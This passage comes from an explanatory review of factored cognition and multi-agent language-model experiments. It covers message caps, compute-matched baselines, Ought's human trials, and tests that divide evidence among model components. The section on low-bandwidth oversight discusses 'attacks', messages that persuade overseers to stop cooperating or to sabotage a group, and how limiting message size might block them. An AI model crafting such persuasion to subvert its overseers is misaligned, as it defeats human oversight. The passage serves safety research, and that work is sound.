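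A message cap does not stop Ann from working out the chess move alone. To find out whether she does, the experimenter can replace one component at a time with a weaker model, keeping everything else the same. If the team plays badly with a weak model in Ann's place but as well as before with one in Ben's, Ann was doing the thinking. If every replacement makes the team play slightly worse, the thinking was probably shared among the components. Replacing all the components at once also helps answer the safety question, because if the team still succeeds, it did not need a strong member.

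A drop in the score is ambiguous, because a weak model may fail to follow the protocol even when it can do the reasoning. Chu and Shen ran a lookup test in which the component with the query was supposed to send it first. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, left the query out in 32 of 50 exchanges. The final reader, also Gemma, answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where it received both the query and the right table entry. The messages have to be checked too, because an experimenter who saw only the overall score of 35 out of 50 might have concluded that Gemma couldn't do the lookup.

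Park and colleagues made a swap in the other direction. They compared teams whose members speak in turn with teams whose members all speak at once. In both, a separate model read the messages and made the decision. When two Qwen3 models filled all the roles, speaking in turn worked better. When GPT-5.5 made the decision and the Qwen3 models still wrote the messages, speaking at once worked better.

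They also took fixed transcripts and added correct conclusions that combined facts already in them. This raised the success rate by 14.6 and 17.7 percentage points when the Qwen3 models made the decisions, but by only 5.7 and 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 did, probably because GPT-5.5 could draw many of those conclusions without help. The same messages can therefore go with different divisions of labour depending on which model reads them, and capping the messages doesn't show which division occurred.

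### The planner problem

Suppose the planner is the component that reads all four files of the invoice program, and it puts its questions about the currency units into the team's instructions. Each of the other components reads one file, does very little reasoning and sends a single sentence. A weak model could replace any of them. The planner found the fault before the team started, but by every test so far this looks like a perfect division of labour.

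A short plan can contain a solution. The number of the faulty line takes only 12 bits, and a 300-token plan can hold about 5,000 bits. The planner can also convey the answer indirectly, with just a question about the right line.

The remedy is to treat the planner like any other component. Its instructions count towards the message cap, and the experimenter limits the information it receives and how much reasoning it can do. The experimenter also tests the planner alone on the task, under the same limits, as a baseline. If it can't solve the task alone, it can't have put a complete solution into the plan, except by luck. If it can, the test doesn't settle whether the plan contained the solution, because a planner able to find the fault may still have written only steps that apply to any program, such as "list the units each function expects".

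The experimenter can test whether the plan revealed the fault by giving the plan to one weak component that has only its own file. If that component can now identify the fault, the plan revealed it.

It also helps to write the plan before generating the case. A plan written before anyone has seen the invoice program can't contain the number of the faulty line. It can still contain a clever method, like the program that Ought's workers follow or the protocols in the Llama tests. Whether to count the method as part of the team's ability depends on the question being asked. If a bad actor could find the method in a textbook, the components only need to be able to follow it. But if only a very capable model could invent the method, the team still depends on such a model.

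### What messages add beyond extra computation

A team may also beat a single component just because it uses more computation. *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes how to account for this.

If the components' private evidence, taken together, adds no information about the answer beyond what the shared context provides, then the messages can't add any either. This theorem holds because the messages are made from the shared context, the private evidence and random choices unrelated to the answer, and processing information can't create more of it. An ideal reasoner would therefore do equally well with or without the transcript. The evidence has to be considered together because in cases like the coin game, each piece is useless alone but the combination is informative.

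Real models aren't ideal reasoners. They often do better when they reason for longer or try several times, and a discussion is one way to use that extra computation. So when all components see the same evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares the team with a vote among independent solo runs that use the same number of tokens.

The number of solo runs follows from what each call reads and writes. Suppose K components each write one reply in each of T rounds. That makes KT calls. From the second round on, each component also reads the K − 1 replies that the others wrote in the round before. If r is the reply's share of the tokens in one solo run, the equivalent number of runs is

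KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

For example, suppose five components run for three rounds with a prompt of 600 tokens and replies of 200 tokens, so r is 0.25. The team makes 15 calls and reads 40 replies from other members. Those replies add 8,000 tokens, as many as ten more solo runs would use, so the fair comparison is a vote among 25 solo runs. Many papers would instead compare this team with a single run.

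Researchers can claim that a team gained from its messages only if the solo runs used at least as much of each resource being compared. If some solo method did as well as the team or better without using more of any of these resources, the team had no gain over the best solo method. The resources can include tokens, money, time and tool use.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single run, in which the model takes its most probable token at every step, and a vote among several runs. Teams beat the single run in 123 of these paired comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 wins over the single run were within the noise. Across the eight studies with voting or resource-matched baselines, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points behind the baseline.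 In the ninth, which compared accuracy at similar cost without matching individual questions, they were 2 points ahead.

The results of these nine studies point in the same direction, but they are a poor guide to how often teams help in general. Six of the studies were designed as sceptical audits, and one contributed 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges both problems.

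He also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five copies debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, for three rounds. All copies saw the same question, so by the theorem they had no information to exchange. The debaters got 56.7% right using 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote among 16 solo runs got 58.1% right using 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the vote scoring 6.5 points higher to the debate scoring 3.5 points higher, so a small benefit from debating is still possible. The debate ended with all five copies agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent runs.

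A second task did divide the evidence among the components, which had to choose among four candidates using ten criteria. Every component saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of the other six, which favoured the right one, so the components had to pool what they knew. The table gives the results for 200 questions.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
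|---|---|---|
| One component with all the evidence, single run | 92.5% | 777 |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with divided evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among 5 components, no messages | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 runs, no messages | 1.0% | 23,002 |

In the last three rows, debate raised the score from 1% to 18% with nearly the same resources, but 18% is worse than guessing. The votes score so badly because most components start out favouring the wrong candidate, and more votes make that choice more certain. Someone who saw only those rows would probably still conclude that the messages worked, because the evidence was divided and the gain looks like a team pooling what its members know.

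The debate with messages from other questions is a placebo. Each message was about the right length but came from a different case, so it couldn't contain the evidence the team needed. The placebo did better than the real debate. When a component and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with placebo messages. Any interruption seems to have helped components abandon a shared mistake. Only 6% of the questions had every component mention all of its private criteria.

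The placebo is an imperfect control because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate, and because the same four candidate names appear in every question, so a message from another case could still push a component towards a particular name. A larger model might also pool the evidence much better than this one did. But the placebo is easy to add to any test with a message cap, and it would have revealed a mistake here that matching the tokens did not.

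## Experiments with people who each see a small part

The first direct attempts to test factored cognition used people instead of language models. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought had participants solve puzzles in ten-minute shifts, answer questions about texts they saw only in pieces, and judge arguments one step at a time.

People differ in skill and knowledge far more than copies of a model do, and they can't forget a task on request. In July 2018, Ought had a first version of its software but had tried it with only one user at a time. Someone who splits a question and answers every part still remembers the whole question, so the parts aren't really isolated. An experimenter has to give each part to someone else to learn how much harder the work gets with what Ought called "true isolation".

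### Relay

The simplest test was Relay, a web application that Ben Goldhaber built for Ought. Each participant got ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One of the easier puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Participants worked in a shared document and a code editor, and when they left, the next person took over both. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check.

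Participants could divide the work however they liked. There was no message cap, and the document could grow to any length, but the ten-minute limit restricted how much of it anyone could read. One player needed the full ten minutes to read a ten-page document. The time limit therefore worked as a context cap, though a looser one for fast readers.

According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They solved four of the problems.

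Lack of time may explain part of this apparent failure. The average problem got only seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and the organisers guessed that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five attempts, so a solo worker with the same total time would probably have left many of them unsolved too. Ought didn't run that comparison, so nobody knows how much dividing the work hurt performance.

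The four successes are just as hard to interpret. If each player had a 1.5% chance of solving a given problem alone in ten minutes, seven independent attempts per problem would solve about 10% of the problems, or four out of 40. Most players would have needed more than ten minutes, but a few may have been very fast or already known the trick. On a problem called Prize Strings, players did build on each other's work and reached the answer in three shifts. But one person could plausibly solve the problem in those 30 minutes, so a single player could have contributed the key idea.

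The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. One line of their program contained a mistake that was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Players did better when a predecessor left them a step that made sense by itself. On a problem about primes, for instance, someone had noted that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that test without understanding the rest.

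Participants took several attempts to learn this way of working. They had to stop trying to make as much progress as possible and spend part of their shift preparing the work for the next person. The strategies that seemed to help were restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for the finished parts, and keeping a task list that marked good next steps.

The participants had the same time limit but differed in ability. Some could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time, so Ought couldn't tell whether a relay failed because the work was divided or because of who took part. Prior knowledge matters too, because someone who recognises a standard type of puzzle can use a method that no one sent them. The application also had a chat for discussing strategy, and hints could pass through it without appearing in the notes.

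Random assignment would deal with most of this. The experimenter would randomly assign people from one pool to relay teams or solo work. For each relay of seven ten-minute shifts, one solo worker would get 70 minutes. Seven other people would get ten minutes each, without anyone else's notes, to measure how often someone solves the puzzle in one shift.

### Mosaic

Mosaic imposed much more structure. Each participant saw one workspace containing a question, and could answer it or split it into sub-questions for other people. Suppose the question is whether the author of a passage admires a certain botanist. The first participant might leave the passage unopened and ask what paragraph 2 says about the botanist's methods, with a pointer to that paragraph. The person who gets this sub-question can open paragraph 2 but isn't told why it was asked. Once the answers come back, another participant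 combines them.

A scheduler assigned the workspaces so that two people never worked on the same one and participants dealt with sub-questions before the question that depended on them. Each workspace had a time budget, which a participant could use or pass on to a sub-question.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, for a total of about 50 participant-hours. Six of the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and six had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI safety) and similar organisations. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, confirmed that they knew the research background. They understood why they shouldn't just read the passage and answer, which a random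 group of equally clever people might not have.

Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, so the participants finished only a few. Dividing the work made it roughly twelve times as slow. If Ought measured elapsed time while several people worked at once, the total labour was even greater. The figure for one person is a general estimate, since Ought didn't time a matched group of people working alone.

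Participants were less isolated than the design suggests. One person can take up to 40 turns of 90 seconds in an hour, and with so few people in a session, the same person probably saw several parts of one question. Each turn was also between 15% and 30% of the time a solo reader would need for the whole task. A participant who remembered three or four turns could therefore have done much of the work that Mosaic was supposed to divide among several people.

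Ought thought its participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time. But it described the sessions as exploratory and drew almost no conclusion about factored cognition, which had seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters (about 100 tokens) in and out of each workspace, so slow and fast readers see the same amount.

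### Why oracles answered some of the questions

To fit more interesting questions into an hour, Ought added "oracles", participants with unlimited time and all the background information. Oracles answered the sub-questions that would teach the researchers least, leaving the other participants to work on those where decomposition might fail. For example, if everyone agrees that people can divide the job of finding a botanist's birthplace in a passage, having an oracle answer that question saves several people 20 minutes.

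Oracles save a lot of time, but each one has seen everything. Suppose a participant asks whether a remark in paragraph 3 is sarcastic. The oracle knows from the rest of the passage that the author dislikes the botanist, and answers yes. That answer may settle the original question, even though no participant with a small context worked it out.

The researchers also have to decide which sub-questions are easy to divide, and a wrong guess hides the difficulty they are looking for. They could check by giving a random sample of the oracle's questions to people who see only the relevant paragraph. If those people answer as well as the oracle, then the oracle saved time without hiding that difficulty.

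### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later moved from producing answers to checking them. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), it asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then built the best case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined each step.

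The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal. Others saw the main claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, and judged how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined the answers for each step by taking a chosen percentile, and accepted the claim only if every result was above a chosen threshold.

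Ought also tested shallower versions, in which judges saw the claim with quotes but no subclaims, or the claim alone. It collected 2,722 judgments in all. Among the settings where at least 80% of accepted claims were true, the table gives results for those that accepted the most true claims.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
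| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The first row shows how well the judges did without evidence, like the blank page in the invoice example. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so the better scores in the other rows must come mostly from the quotes.

The comparison between the second and third rows matters more for factored cognition, because only the third row divides an argument into steps and combines the verdicts. In the second row, one kind of judge sees one small piece of evidence. The third row did four percentage points better, but each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and Ought acknowledges that its results don't show whether the two differ. Judges of the main claim in the third row also saw somewhat more text, which should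 have helped them.

Even 69% is probably too high, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each row after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy in the third row drops to 59%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it drops to 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The settings matter this much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step.

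Because every step must pass, such disagreement can cause true claims to be rejected. The full trees had 4.2 steps on average. If errors were independent, accepting 42% of the true claims would imply that each step of a true claim passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a tree with 50 steps would almost never pass. To accept 90% of true claims with 50 steps, the judges would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would handle harder claims, and they may, but only if the steps also become much more reliable.

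Some errors occurred because the relevant evidence didn't fit in a 200-character quote. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review makes clear that they are adults, but only through scattered details, such as one character being a college graduate, so the second expert couldn't find a short quote that said so. In other reviews, a whole paragraph conveyed praise even though no single sentence in it was positive.

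Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined as errors, they didn't notice that some part of the claim had no support. A reader of the whole review can notice that a topic never comes up, but a judge who sees only two quotes can't tell whether the evidence is missing from the whole review. The rebuttals consisted only of quotes, so the second expert couldn't point out the gap. Ought suggested allowing explanations in the rebuttals.

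The trial lacked a useful baseline, a single judge who spends as long on the full review as all the judges together spent on its tree. Full trees averaged over 30 judgments, so that judge would have had plenty of time to read the review. The people who did read a whole review supplied the correct answers, so they couldn't also serve as a baseline.

The trial also clearly has the planner problem. The person who built each tree had read the entire review, chosen a claim that suited a small tree, and picked out the few hundred characters that mattered. At best, the trial shows that people can split up the work of checking an argument after someone with the full context has found it.

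Short excerpts may be a poor basis for judgment even when one person sees the entire argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a trial in which people with limited access to a passage read arguments for two competing answers, and then counter-arguments. The exchange didn't make them more accurate, and an earlier trial with one argument per side had the same result. So part of the trouble in Ought's trial may have come from arguing by excerpt, a problem that dividing the steps didn't cause and couldn't fix.

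### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

Paul Christiano had considered a limit far smaller than four hundred characters. In his approach to alignment, the AI learns to handle questions the way a person called the overseer does, and a tree of copies of the overseer defines what the AI should eventually be able to do. William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that people were picturing two very different overseers.

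A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and delegates the rest. Saunders asks whether such overseers could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of them knew the material and each had fifteen minutes with the book. Ought's thought experiment uses this high-bandwidth version, and Relay is close to it.

A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit covers the original question and every answer to a sub-question. The overseer must pass anything else to other copies by pointer, without looking at it.

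The limit is this strict for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about an "attack", a message that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Consulting ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. But if each copy sees only very simple messages, and none of those is an attack, an attack on the group has to be more complicated than an attack on one person.

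Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ queries would be safe and a set of 10³⁰ unsafe. Human testers could cover roughly the equivalent of the smaller set. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year of work by ten people would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random queries, a range that includes 10⁸.

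Specifying one of 10⁸ equally likely inputs takes log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 27 bits, and one of 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders equates this range with 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. At 3.7 bits per token of ordinary prose, the limits are even smaller, about 7 and 27 tokens.

By comparison, 400 characters of English carry about 400 bits, enough to distinguish 10¹²⁰ messages. So even Ought's tightest limits were far above the size that Christiano considered unsafe, and none of these trials tested low-bandwidth oversight.

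Saunders also notes that because the set of permitted inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Low-bandwidth overseers therefore cannot do any task that a lookup table cannot do, however many copies of it are used. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 responses a year, one person would take 500 years to fill in a table of 10⁸ entries, and a hundred people would take five years.

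Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program called Affable that stores what people do in a lookup table and reuses it. He taught it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computer program. After he answered the question for two short expressions, Affable could evaluate every later one without a person. But Elkins supplied the method, and nobody has a comparable method for open-ended thinking. Christiano regards finding one as a major research problem.

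Christiano also gives a rough criterion for when a sub-question is simpler than its parent question. He picks questions at random, with half of the picks being sub-questions of other random questions, and counts a question as more complex the less likely it is to come up. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it followed from the Spanish flu, so the question about the date is more common, and therefore simpler, than either of those. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a parent leads to each particular one 1/32 as often as the parent itself comes up. The sub-question therefore counts as simpler only if it leaves out about log₂ 32 = 5 bits about where it came from. Christiano expects to replace this definition with a better one. The idea is still useful for spotting a planner that gives the answer away, because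 a question about line 212 of the invoice program leaves out almost nothing about where it came from.

### Objections and replies

Critics of factored cognition argue that insight requires a lot of knowledge to be active at once. On this view, a person's understanding consists of a huge number of small patterns, each of which responds only when something relevant comes up. Someone in a meeting may say nothing for an hour and then remember that last week she tried what a colleague is proposing. In a tree of workers, she would have handed in her report and left before her colleague made the proposal. In science, a newcomer might need a week to learn what others have found, and a worker with less time would never add anything.

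Defenders reply that the knowledge can be spread over many workers. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one worker can know the first and another the second, and neither needs to understand the whole theory. A search can replace a flash of insight, with many workers proposing ideas and others testing them. The testing is then crucial, because a large search will also turn up bad ideas that happen to fool the testers. This approach also assumes that people can write down the relevant knowledge. The judges couldn't see that the activists were adults, which suggests that this is hard even for a film review, though a larger tree might have collected the scattered hints.

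Christiano concedes part of the objection. He takes an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach, in which a person who learned to translate French by seeing many sentences can't explain how they do it. If no worker sees a whole sentence, that skill is lost and the translation gets worse. Christiano would accept the loss as long as the group can still learn from outside sources, including human translators, and can become arbitrarily capable in other ways, but he leaves open whether it can.

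He is more optimistic about recognising images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and thought the honest player could win quite easily. One debater claims, for example, that the picture shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and then that the ear consists of two lines meeting at a certain angle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then checks. A commenter on Saunders's essay answered that people can also tell two similar faces apart without being able to name a difference, and then the honest player has no argument to break down.

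Another objection is that low-bandwidth oversight would be uncompetitive because passing tiny messages takes so much effort. The usual reply is that nobody has to run the whole tree. A model learns to give the tree's answer in one go, so the size of the tree has little effect on the compute needed to run the model. That reply works for training an aligned model, but it doesn't help in judging a team of weak models that has to exchange all those messages. Whether such a team is a practical danger depends on the overhead. A group with access to cheap models could manage Mosaic's factor of twelve, but a factor of a million would rule out most attempts.

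Finally, a few dozen people can't test a large tree. With two levels of helpers, the tree in Ought's thought experiment has 10,101 people working fifteen minutes each. That is about 2,500 hours of work, 50 times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions, and a third level would bring it to 250,000 hours. Oracles cut off some branches, and software like Affable can reuse answers to repeated questions, but trials with people will always be small compared with the trees in the theory.

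A failure in a small trial is therefore weak evidence about large trees, while a success would have been impressive, which is one reason Ought chose difficult tasks. But if failures never count against the hypothesis, no affordable experiment can refute it. A fairer test would hold the total labour fixed and measure whether accuracy rises as the tree gets deeper and each person sees less. Ought's comparison of shallow and full claim trees was a first step towards such a test, but it had too few trees, and its judges saw different amounts of text.

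## Experiments that divide the evidence and cap the messages

When Ought's judges rejected a true claim about a film, nobody could tell how well a perfect judge would have done with the same excerpts. To avoid this problem, Chu and Shen gave language models small artificial tasks with known probabilities, which let the researchers calculate the best possible forecast from the complete evidence or from exact reports about it. They used these forecasts to work out where a team's answer had gone wrong.

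These experiments distinguish three requirements. Sufficiency means that the message contains what the recipient needs, selection means that the sender finds and sends the relevant evidence, and utilization means that the recipient draws the right conclusion from it. Suppose the component with the price file may only report how likely it thinks a fault is. If it reports "5%", the recipient doesn't learn the currency unit, so the message is insufficient. If the component may send facts but sends a list of function names instead, selection has failed. If it sends "prices are whole cents" and the recipient still blames the tax rate, utilization has failed.

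The main tests used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and capped messages at 64, 256 or 1,024 delivered tokens per case. When the components sent facts, another copy of the model read the messages and made the forecast. When they sent probabilities, a program combined them.

### When a probability is enough

In the monitoring task, three components each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see a shared inspection. Suppose half of all machines are faulty and the inspection is right 75% of the time. If the inspection indicates a fault, the odds of a fault are 3 to 1. If all three sensors then indicate no fault, each reading multiplies the odds by 3/7. A component that knows only the inspection result and its own reading arrives at odds of 9 to 7 and reports a 56% chance of a fault. But all three readings together reduce the odds to 3 × (3/7)³,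 or 81 to 343, which is a 19% chance.

Averaging the reports would give 56%, because every report already includes the inspection. Multiplying the three reported odds and dividing twice by the inspection's odds counts the inspection only once, which gives odds of (9/7)³ / 3² = 81/343. With this corrected pooling, the Qwen teams got the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings. The method works because the sensors make their mistakes independently, so each report contains all the information from its sensor.

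In the connector example, by contrast, both components always report a 50% chance of a match. Chu and Shen measure what such reports leave out with a formula for the reporting loss:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the answer, S is what everyone sees, U is all the private evidence, and P is the list of exact probabilities that the components report. H(Y | S, P) is the entropy remaining in the answer after an ideal reader has seen S and P. It equals the lowest average log loss the reader can achieve. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. For the connectors, the reports leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so Δ is 1 bit. For the sensors, Δ is 0.

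In a harder version of the connector task, the product's capacity and temperature rating also have to meet the order's requirements. At a cap of 64 tokens, pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases (73%). Always answering "not compatible" would be right 72% of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the fault was in the format of the messages. When a program forwarded the specifications and a model read them, all 60 answers were right.

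Chu and Shen then varied Δ from 0 to 1 bit across nine versions of another task, in which each of two components holds a noisy sensor reading and half of a two-part code. For the 27B model, the measured loss from reporting probabilities instead of facts was within 0.03 bits of Δ in every version. The 9B model matched the formula less well. In six of the nine versions, its pooled probabilities scored better than its forecasts from the complete facts, because it gave 19 invalid answers when it read the facts and each carried a large penalty. The formula describes the information in the messages, so a weak model's errors in using that information can hide the predicted difference.

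### Probabilities and preferred answers

In some teams, each member states only what it would do, which conveys even less than a probability. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compare these two kinds of message in a task they call chained parity.

Suppose Ann and Ben have to predict whether the answer to some question is yes. Three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Ann sees b₁ and b₃, and Ben sees b₂. The probability of "yes" is

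0.50 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

Let b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. The probability of "yes" is then 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 45%, so the best prediction is "no". Ann and Ben take turns, and the table shows what each would say.

| Round | Speaker | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 70% | yes |
| 2 | Ben | 55% | yes |
| 3 | Ann | 45% | yes |

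At first Ann knows only that b₁ raises the probability to 70%, since the other two terms depend on Ben's bit and average out to zero. Ben subtracts 15 points because his bit is −1, and says 55%. If his bit had been +1, he would have said 85%, so Ann can work out his bit from his answer and then calculate the last term. But if they exchange only preferred answers, Ben says "yes" whichever bit he has, because both 55% and 85% are above half, so Ann learns nothing from him and repeats her first answer.

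Shi and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of bits. If different histories always lead to different probabilities, each probability message adds one bit of evidence, and the last speaker arrives at the exact probability. If the first weight is larger than the second, every preferred answer repeats the first bit. With the three weights above, exchanging answers leads to the worse prediction in a quarter of cases, but the loss in accuracy is small because the evidence in those cases is nearly balanced. Averaged over all the bits, Ann and Ben are right 72.5% of the time with probabilities and 70% with answers.

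Probabilities convey information here, unlike in the connector result, because every step of the chain has its own weight, so each bit visibly changes the number. If the formula contained only the term b₁b₂, Ann would always report 50%, as the components with the connectors do.

A probability can also carry many bits. After k rounds it can take 2ᵏ possible values, so a chain of 30 bits with halving weights requires a number precise to about nine decimal places. One-bit messages would have been enough for Ann and Ben. If Ann sent b₁ and Ben replied with b₂, Ann could compute the probability exactly. They failed because every message had to be the speaker's preferred answer, and a larger message cap would not have helped.

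### Two halves of a maze

Shi and colleagues also used a maze task in which even unlimited messages didn't help. The task comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The mazes are grids of text, mostly six cells by six. Two models each get a copy of the same maze, with a different half of the cells replaced by question marks, and have to find a route. They must agree on every move, but they may write whatever they like for up to 50 turns.

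Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes in three settings. In the first, one model received the complete map, and half of the models solved nearly all the mazes. In the second, one model received both half-maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse. In the third, two copies of the same model received one half-map each, and almost every model did significantly worse than it had alone. A single model with both half-maps is a very good solo baseline because it has the same evidence as the pair. The difference between its results and the pair's comes from having to communicate and agree.

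In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The mistake wasn't immediately apparent because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way. OpenAI's o3, which did much better in pairs, began by defining a complete coordinate system and asking for the cells it was missing. GPT-4.1-mini could also solve mazes alone, but its first message explained only the symbols.

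Davidson and colleagues found that a stronger model could close much of the gap for a weaker one by leading the first few turns. This may be because the stronger model settles the coordinates, but it may also have planned part of the route by then. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the stronger model define the coordinates without showing it the map.

Shi and colleagues used mazes with a single correct route from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two copies of a model each saw the maze with 18 cells missing. Each cell is either wall or path, so 18 bits would have completed a copy's map. The copies exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they could send their full responses, but GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze.

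The result is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, because only finished mazes count as successes. The route has at least ten moves, so a team that gets 70% of its moves right would finish only about 3% of mazes, and a team needs to get about 98% right to finish 85%. Each model also saw only the other's latest message and was prompted to hurry. The experiment shows that removing a message cap doesn't guarantee success, but a better prompt might have helped a great deal.

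Exchanging the models' stated probabilities for the four possible moves was usually no better than exchanging their preferred moves. The probabilities were poorly calibrated; in calibrated forecasts, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to adjust each forecast before passing it on. Exchanging the adjusted forecasts worked better, at least doubling the success rate of all four models after four rounds.

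But the network had also learned something about the mazes. With this start and goal, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a simple rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with a 50% chance each for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained network, so most of that model's gain may have come from general knowledge about the mazes that the correction added, rather than from better communication. For GPT-5, the trained network did slightly better than the rule.

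### Asking before answering

Chu and Shen's lookup task is INDEX with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, so the team should need far fewer bits if the component with the query sends the first message. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 cases with a cap of 64 tokens.

| Method | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Query first, then the table holder replies | 100 | 100 |
| Discussion in turns | 96 | 100 |
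| A program sends the first entries that fit | 74 | 74 |
| The table holder picks entries without the query | 66 | 69 |
| Pooled probabilities | 52 | 52 |

Many of the 74 correct answers in the third row were guesses. The program could fit seven entries into the message, and the requested entry was among them in only 29 cases. If the reader got all of those right, it also got 45 of the other 71 right. That is better than a coin toss, partly because the reader had been given the fact that exactly half of each table's entries were "yes" and could use the seven it saw to improve its guesses about the rest.

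The model that picked its own entries did worse because it sent fewer. Chu and Shen had advised it to send at most five, and the 9B model sent 2.8 on average. Since it couldn't know which entry the team needed, every entry it left out reduced the team's chances.

To check that asking first helped because the query was private, Chu and Shen ran the same cases with a query that everyone could see. They then compared the advantage of asking first in the two conditions:

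D = (loss without asking − loss with asking), query private
 − (loss without asking − loss with asking), query public

With a public query, both methods got all 100 cases right, so asking did not help. For the 27B model, D was 0.70 bits (95% interval 0.61 to 0.79). A coin-toss forecast has a loss of 1 bit, so asking first removed most of the uncertainty.

The team can do this task within 64 tokens without a conversation. The one-way messages were longer than necessary because they spelled out a label for every entry. When a program wrote the table in hexadecimal instead, a 64-entry table and the query together took at most 33 tokens, and the reader got all 50 sampled cases right.

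With 1,024 entries, asking first helped again. Under a 64-token cap, only part of the hexadecimal table fit, and the reader got 18 of 25 cases right, compared with 25 of 25 for asking first. Under a 256-token cap, the reader received the whole table but still got only 22 right until Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance. There were only three errors, but the reader had the evidence it needed each time, so missing information can't explain them.

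Models can exchange few tokens and still use a lot of computation. With the 1,024-entry tables, asking first delivered only 28 tokens per case, but the models used about 42,600 tokens in total. Sending the whole table delivered 244 tokens and used about 5,100 in total, roughly an eighth as many.

### Evidence that nobody mentions

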